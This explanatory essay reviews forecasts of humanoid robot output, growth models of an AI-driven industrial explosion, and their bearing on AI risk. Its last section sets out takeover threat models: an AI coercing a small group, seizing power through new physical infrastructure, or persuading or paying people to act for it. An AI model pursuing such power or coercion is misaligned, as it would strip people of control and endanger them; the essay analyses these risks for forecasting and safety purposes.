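Humanoid output has kept growing almost as fast as the earlier trend. The count in Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025* matches Epoch AI's estimate for 2025. Counterpoint Research (2026) counted more than 22,000 shipments in the first half of 2026, nearly four times as many as a year earlier. Another 16,000 or more shipped between July and September, according to DIGITIMES's *全球人形機器人3Q26出貨量突破1.6萬台 中國雙雄穩居市佔領頭羊* (2026), bringing the nine-month total to over 38,000. If the fourth quarter only matches the third,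 the year's total will be about 54,000, a doubling roughly every seven months.

Other counts for the first half of 2026 differ a good deal. The research firm IDC counted nearly 25,000 humanoids, according to Gasgoo's *IDC* (2026). ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) gives 19,100 from Smart Analytics Global and over 30,000 from a Chinese industry alliance that counted only Chinese companies. These differences hardly affect Todd's question, since every count is tens of thousands of times smaller than a billion a year.

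Most of the robots come from China, which had about 78% of the market in IDC's count. The Chinese company AgiBot alone had built 20,000 humanoids by September, according to Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026). Tesla and Figure each shipped a few hundred or fewer in 2025, according to figures from the research firm Omdia reported by Fortune (2026). Epoch AI finds that Chinese parts suppliers, robot makers and customers are close together and can improve their products quickly. A car plant in Michigan or Bavaria that converted to making robots would start without those suppliers and customers nearby.

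Few of these robots do the kind of work Todd has in mind. Counterpoint Research put manufacturing at 13% of the market and warehousing and logistics at 5%, and DIGITIMES reports that shops, theme parks and other public places drove the latest growth. Demand for them still gives suppliers a reason to expand, but it is weak evidence of how fast output would grow if factories and building firms wanted robots.

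Forecasters who don't assume a sudden leap in ability expect far fewer robots than Todd. IDC (2026) predicts just over 510,000 shipments in 2030, about as many as today's supply of reducers could support. Zaccone, Tunstall and Ausubel (2026), in *When will androids outnumber humans?*, model a path from 10,000 humanoids in 2025 to a billion in use by 2050, without robots building robots. They took both endpoints from other people's estimates, so the model isn't independent evidence that the world will reach a billion. The number of robots in the model grows by an average of 58% a year, well below the yearly doubling in Todd's slower case.

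## Robots building robots, economic growth and AI risk

Todd's five-year estimate leaves out any help from AI or from the robots themselves, so he thinks it is probably too long. A world with such capable robots would probably also have AI that could manage factory construction, and the first robots could work on building sites day and night. Todd guesses that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at practically every cognitive task, could make the scale-up 2 to 10 times faster than anything in history. If robot output followed the pattern Kokotajlo saw in wartime aircraft, it would take 12 years to reach a billion a year. The speed-up Todd guesses would shorten that to between 14 months and six years.

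Kokotajlo's guess, at the fast end, was that robot output could reach a billion a year within about a year of superintelligence arriving, if the superintelligence directed every stage of the work and governments waived the red tape. Todd replied that a fivefold speed-up over a human effort sounded plausible.

From the 2026 level of about 54,000 robots a year, Kokotajlo's schedule would require output to double every 26 days. Refitting the car plants would take at least half of that year, and gearbox makers would also have to expand enormously. A superintelligence might find ways around these constraints, but Kokotajlo admitted that he was hand-waving, and the industrial record can't show whether it would.

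Todd didn't expect robthe robots' labour to matter much at first, because factories could still hire plenty of people. Later, factories might run out of people to hire, while the number of robots could keep growing.

### Workers that a factory can make

The same number of workers won't produce twice as much in a factory twice as big, and extra factories would have nobody to staff them. This is why reinvestment does so little for growth today. Binder notes that Americans consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and that most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment.

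Robots would let an economy manufacture its own workers. Twice as many workers with twice as many tools can make about twice as much, and some of that output can go into more workers and tools. The resulting rapid growth in physical production is called an industrial explosion. If the robots and the AI controlling them also improve technology, each doubling could come sooner than the last.

In their note for Forethought, Davidson and Hadshar imagine a network of factories that together make every part and machine the network needs, so no single robot has to copy itself. They expect AI to direct human workers first, which they think could raise physical output about tenfold. They estimate this by multiplying a twofold gain from better workers, a threefold gain from better-run firms and a twofold gain from office workers moving into manual jobs.

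The tripling looks too high. In the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder starts from data showing that a highly productive American plant makes about 50% more from the same inputs than an average one. He attributes only a third of the spread between plants to things AI could fix, such as poor management. Fixing them would raise an average plant's output by about a sixth.

### How soon a robot pays for itself

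Davidson and Hadshar estimate how quickly robots could multiply by asking how long one would take to earn back its own cost. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. They assume that a robot does three times as much work by running day and night, and twice as much again because AI directs it as well as the most productive people work. That comes to $240,000 of work a year. With a robot costing about $100,000:

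$100,000 ÷ $240,000 a year ≈ 0.42 years, or 5 months

If the owners spent all the earnings on new robots, the number of robots would double every five months. Davidson and Hadshar think this is too fast, mainly because of the factories. The price of a robot today includes only a small share of the cost of a factory that might last ten years. If the number of robots doubled every year, their owners would have to pay for new factories within that year, making the factory part of the cost about ten times higher. Building factories quickly is also expensive. They normally take one or two years to build, and a five-month doubling would require new ones within weeks.

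These penalties become small if robots double every two years, so they lengthen the estimate only to between one and two years. The estimate then falls back to about a year or less, because AI could replace the engineers and managers whose pay might account for half the cost of building a robot.

They put more trust in a second method. American manufacturing each year produces value equal to about half that of its buildings and equipment, so reproducing them would take roughly two years. Better management by AI could shorten that to a year or less. But they call the work a rough research note, and say at one point that the first real-world doublings would probably take "a few years". The most recent doubling of the world's stock of robots took six years.

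By the same arithmetic, Todd's $10,000 robot would pay for itself in about 15 days, but nobody could build the next factory that quickly. So once robots are reasonably cheap, making them even cheaper does little to speed up growth.

### Binder's model of a whole economy

Binder estimates the growth rate from what each industry needs in order to expand, using the same kind of input-output tables as in his estimate of how much work needs hands. The tables show, for instance, how much electricity and ore an aluminium smelter buys. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s. Binder combines the American tables for 2017 with records of the buildings and equipment each industry owns. For the economy to grow in balance, every industry's output has to cover three uses:

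output = materials and services used up + replacement of worn-out capital + growth rate × capital needed

Suppose an economy made only machinery. To produce $100 of machinery a year, it needs $100 of machines in place, uses up $40 of its own output and replaces $10 of worn-out machines. That leaves $50 to add to its $100 of machines, so it can grow at a rate of 0.5 a year. Binder solves the same problem for 398 industries at once, assuming that AI and robots do all the work but production methods otherwise stay as they were in 2017.

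The first part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* gives a maximum growth rate of 0.56 a year if factories keep their present hours, or 0.79 if they run around the clock except for normal maintenance. Growth compounds continuously, so the doubling time is 0.69 divided by the rate. Binder then makes the conditions less favourable one at a time, and each row below includes the changes in the rows above it.

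| Assumption | Rate, present hours | Doubling time | Rate, 24/7 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.61 | 1.1 years | 0.85 | 0.8 years |
| Pay for robots and computing | 0.56 | 1.2 years | 0.79 | 0.9 years |
| Costlier mining and energy | 0.51 | 1.4 years | 0.70 | 1.0 years |
| Delays in building and installing | 0.45 | 1.5 years | 0.59 | 1.2 years |
| People consume part of the output | 0.23 | 3.0 years | 0.32 | 2.2 years |

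Robots matter surprisingly little in these results. In the fastest-growing economy, making robots is 1.4% of output, compared with 17% for machinery and almost 20% for construction. Binder assumes a robot body costs $30,000. In his own figures, a tenfold rise in the cost of robots and computing cuts the growth rate by about 40%, from 0.79 to 0.46, so he overstates when he says it wouldn't significantly affect growth. Even then, the economy would double in a year and a half.

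He also thinks it is too conservative to assume 2017 methods. An automated mine doesn't need an office, a payroll department or trucks with cabs. Cheap labour could also make some older methods attractive again. A 1940s steel mill, for example, needed more workers than a modern one but less machinery per ton of steel. Binder estimates that changes like these would raise the maximum rate to between 1 and 2 a year, a doubling every four to eight months. Replacing fossil fuels with solar power and batteries would lower the rate, from 0.79 to 0.45 with 2017 methods and factories running around the clock.

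### The slow start

Today's economy can't grow at these rates immediately, because it makes too many consumer goods and services and too little machinery and metal. Machinery is 1.1% of American output, and its share would have to rise about 16-fold. Binder modelled this shift without letting people's consumption fall below its present level. Energy was the slowest essential industry to grow, because it is already large and needs a lot of equipment to expand. After allowing for construction delays and plausible saving rates, he found that energy output would take roughly four to five years to double, and a little over two years to double again.

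Binder's robot numbers are well below Todd's. With factories running around the clock, the model reaches about 20 million robots in the fourth year and hundreds of millions by the eighth. Todd's converted car plants would make more than that in a single year. Part of the gap is because Binder models only the United States, while Todd counts car plants worldwide. Binder's modeled economy also would have little use for a billion robots that early, because it is short of power stations and machine tools, and robots add little without factories to work in.

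Binder also tested whether investors could speed things up by dismantling existing buildings and equipment for other uses. Even with unrealistically little waste, this saved only a few months, because most existing capital makes things people still need, and much of the rest is housing, shops and offices. Todd's plan for car plants could still make robots arrive much sooner without making energy output double much sooner. But Binder's result suggests that a billion robots a year would transform the economy more slowly than one might expect from that number.

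### Possible or likely?

Vasco Grilo, who writes about AI risk on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues in *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026) that Binder shows an industrial explosion is possible but says "very little about its likelihood". This basic objection seems right. Binder calculates how fast an economy could grow if machines did everything and investors built whatever growth required. He accepts that full automation may never happen, though he thinks the economists who predict slow growth are really betting that it won't.

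The averages in his tables could also hide a bottleneck. A reader of the series suggested that it might be advanced computer chips, which come from a very complex industry with long lead times. Binder doubted that chips would be the limit, partly because they are such a small share of the capital needed, but he hadn't studied them in detail.

Another reader asked who would want all this output, since nobody buys a car every other day. Binder estimates that giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. An economy that doubles every year would reach that level in three or four years. Growth would continue at that pace only if people wanted a good deal more or governments were competing for power. Binder expects competition to keep investment high. If two equal countries could each grow at 0.8 a year, and one reinvested everything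 while the other reinvested half, the first would have about twice the output of the second after two years.

Binder also relies on people freed from other work to do the tasks robots can't. This assumes these people can learn the work and get to where it is.

### Todd's 30% growth figure

Todd took up the feedback in his later essay for 80,000 Hours. He argues that without robots, growth in AI would eventually run out of uses, perhaps once everyone had "100 PhDs checking every tiny decision". Robotics would then become the most profitable activity in the world. He writes that, according to Epoch AI's models, a general-purpose robot costing under $10,000 would make total output grow by 30% a year. At that pace the economy would double every 2.6 years, which is slower than most of Binder's estimates.

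Todd's footnote leads to Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, where the calculation isn't about robots. They work out how cheap an AI worker would have to be for growth to exceed 30% a year, where s is the share of output that people save and invest:

cost per AI worker ≤ s^(10/7) × $150,000

At a saving rate of 20%, the limit is about $15,000, which happens to be their rough estimate of the cost of enough computing to match a human brain. They explicitly leave out the cost of a robot body. Adding a $10,000 body would raise the required saving rate to about 29%, which is high for a Western country but not for East Asia.

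They also assume that machines wear out slowly. If AI workers and other capital lost about 30% of their value each year, as Todd's robots would because they last only three years, the required saving rate for a $15,000 worker would double to 40%. But a robot that runs day and night could replace about four people, which lowers the cost per worker. So Todd's 30% is a reasonable rough figure, but it isn't derived from the price of a robot.

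Erdil and Besiroglu don't strongly endorse the calculation, because it simplifies so much. They see about an even chance of widespread automation followed by growth this fast by the end of the century. The economists Trammell and Korinek find that, in a range of models, fully automating production would dramatically raise growth, even if machines did no research.

Todd also describes Epoch AI's GATE model, in which growth comes mainly from reinvestment in computer chips. It starts when AI can do 10% of economically important tasks. With the default settings, the economy doubles within five years and is 30 times larger after 15. These models all show fast growth partly because they share the premise that machines can replace people in most or all work. Todd acknowledges that investors in financial markets don't seem to expect such growth and most economists remain sceptical.

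### The case for 10 to 20 years

In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, a discussion in the magazine *Asterisk*, Cotra and Lee disagree about how soon AI could run the physical economy alone. Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes the newsletter *Understanding AI*, thinks it would take 10 to 20 years to go from a working prototype with human abilities to 100 million or a billion affordable, easily repaired robots.

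Lee's main evidence is how slowly earlier robots spread. Six years before the discussion, he visited a university where Starship's delivery robots were carrying lunches. They worked well, and he wrote that they seemed about to be everywhere. The company has grown a lot since then, but its robots still aren't widespread. Lee suspects that repairs, human support and thin profit margins slowed their spread. He thinks a humanoid whose elbow motor wears out after a week would have the same trouble, however good its software.

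Lee's forecast includes the years needed to turn a prototype into something cheap and durable, while Todd mostly assumes such a robot exists and asks how fast factories could make it. Lee also counts robots in use, not yearly production. So the two forecasts are closer than they look, but Lee's suggests that Todd has left out a slow stage. The delivery robots are weaker evidence about a machine that could replace a $30-an-hour worker in thousands of jobs, because such a machine would be much more profitable.

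Ajeya Cotra, who works at the AI evaluator METR, thinks robots are limited more by their software than by their bodies. If so, better software could make existing robots far more useful. She thinks AI will more likely than not be self-sufficient within ten years, meaning it could maintain and expand its own machines and power supply if every human died. Lee gives this less than a 10% chance within 20 years.

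### What the speed means for AI risk

Self-sufficiency matters because an AI that killed everyone without it would soon lose its electricity and spare parts. Cotra guesses that today's AI systems depend on the work of tens of millions of people. If robots reduced that number to a few thousand, an AI trying to seize power might need only a small group, which it could coerce or which might help willingly. Davidson and Hadshar also argue that a faster industrial explosion could let AI overthrow humanity sooner, because many routes to a takeover depend on controlling new physical infrastructure.

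Cotra and Lee also discuss the years before robots can do everything, when AI might direct people through cameras and earpieces. Lee thinks a society run this way would be technically possible a decade or more before robots could replace the people, though he hopes people would refuse. He thinks it would need tens of millions of people, because so many jobs have to be done in particular places. If a mine in Chile needs a person for the last 1% of a job, somebody has to be at that mine. The need for people on site is also a problem for Binder's claim that freed workers could cover whatever robots can't do. Needing so many people is reassuring for safety, since tens of millions are much harder to coerce than a few thousand. But Cotra warns that AI might skip ordinary robots by inventing tiny, partly biological machines that reproduce themselves, in which case a shortage of humanoids would offer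 little protection.

Fast growth could also give one country a large advantage. Binder points out that if production doubles every year, a two-year head start means four times the production, and so potentially four times the weapons. The advantage would be smaller during the slow start: if total output took four years to double, a two-year lead would mean only about 40% more output, although the leader could be much further ahead in machinery. A small country with automated industry could also become more powerful than a populous one without it.

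Todd sorts the main dangers by how quickly AI takes off. In the faster version, AI improves its own software, causing an intelligence explosion over 3 to 12 months, and growth in robots comes later. The main dangers here are sudden loss of control over AI, or a small group using AI to concentrate power. In the slower version, chips and robots drive the change over 5 to 20 years, and the main worry is gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence as the economy and the state stop needing them. Binder describes how this could happen within a country. Governments have had to listen to citizens partly because they needed taxpayers and soldiers. Rulers who live off oil revenue can already ignore their people, and automation could put every government in that position.

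AI software could improve suddenly while robots remained scarce, leaving a very capable AI dependent on people for physical work for years. That would give people time to notice problems and respond, unless the AI could persuade or pay people to act on its behalf.

But a later takeoff isn't necessarily safer. Todd now thinks AI may well improve more slowly after 2028 and then take off in the 2030s. Society would have longer to prepare, but he adds that by then there could be more intense conflict and more robots already in place. If manufacturers spent the intervening years building millions of mediocre humanoids, a sudden improvement in software could turn them into capable workers almost at once, whereas if AI took off in 2027, the robots would still have to be built.
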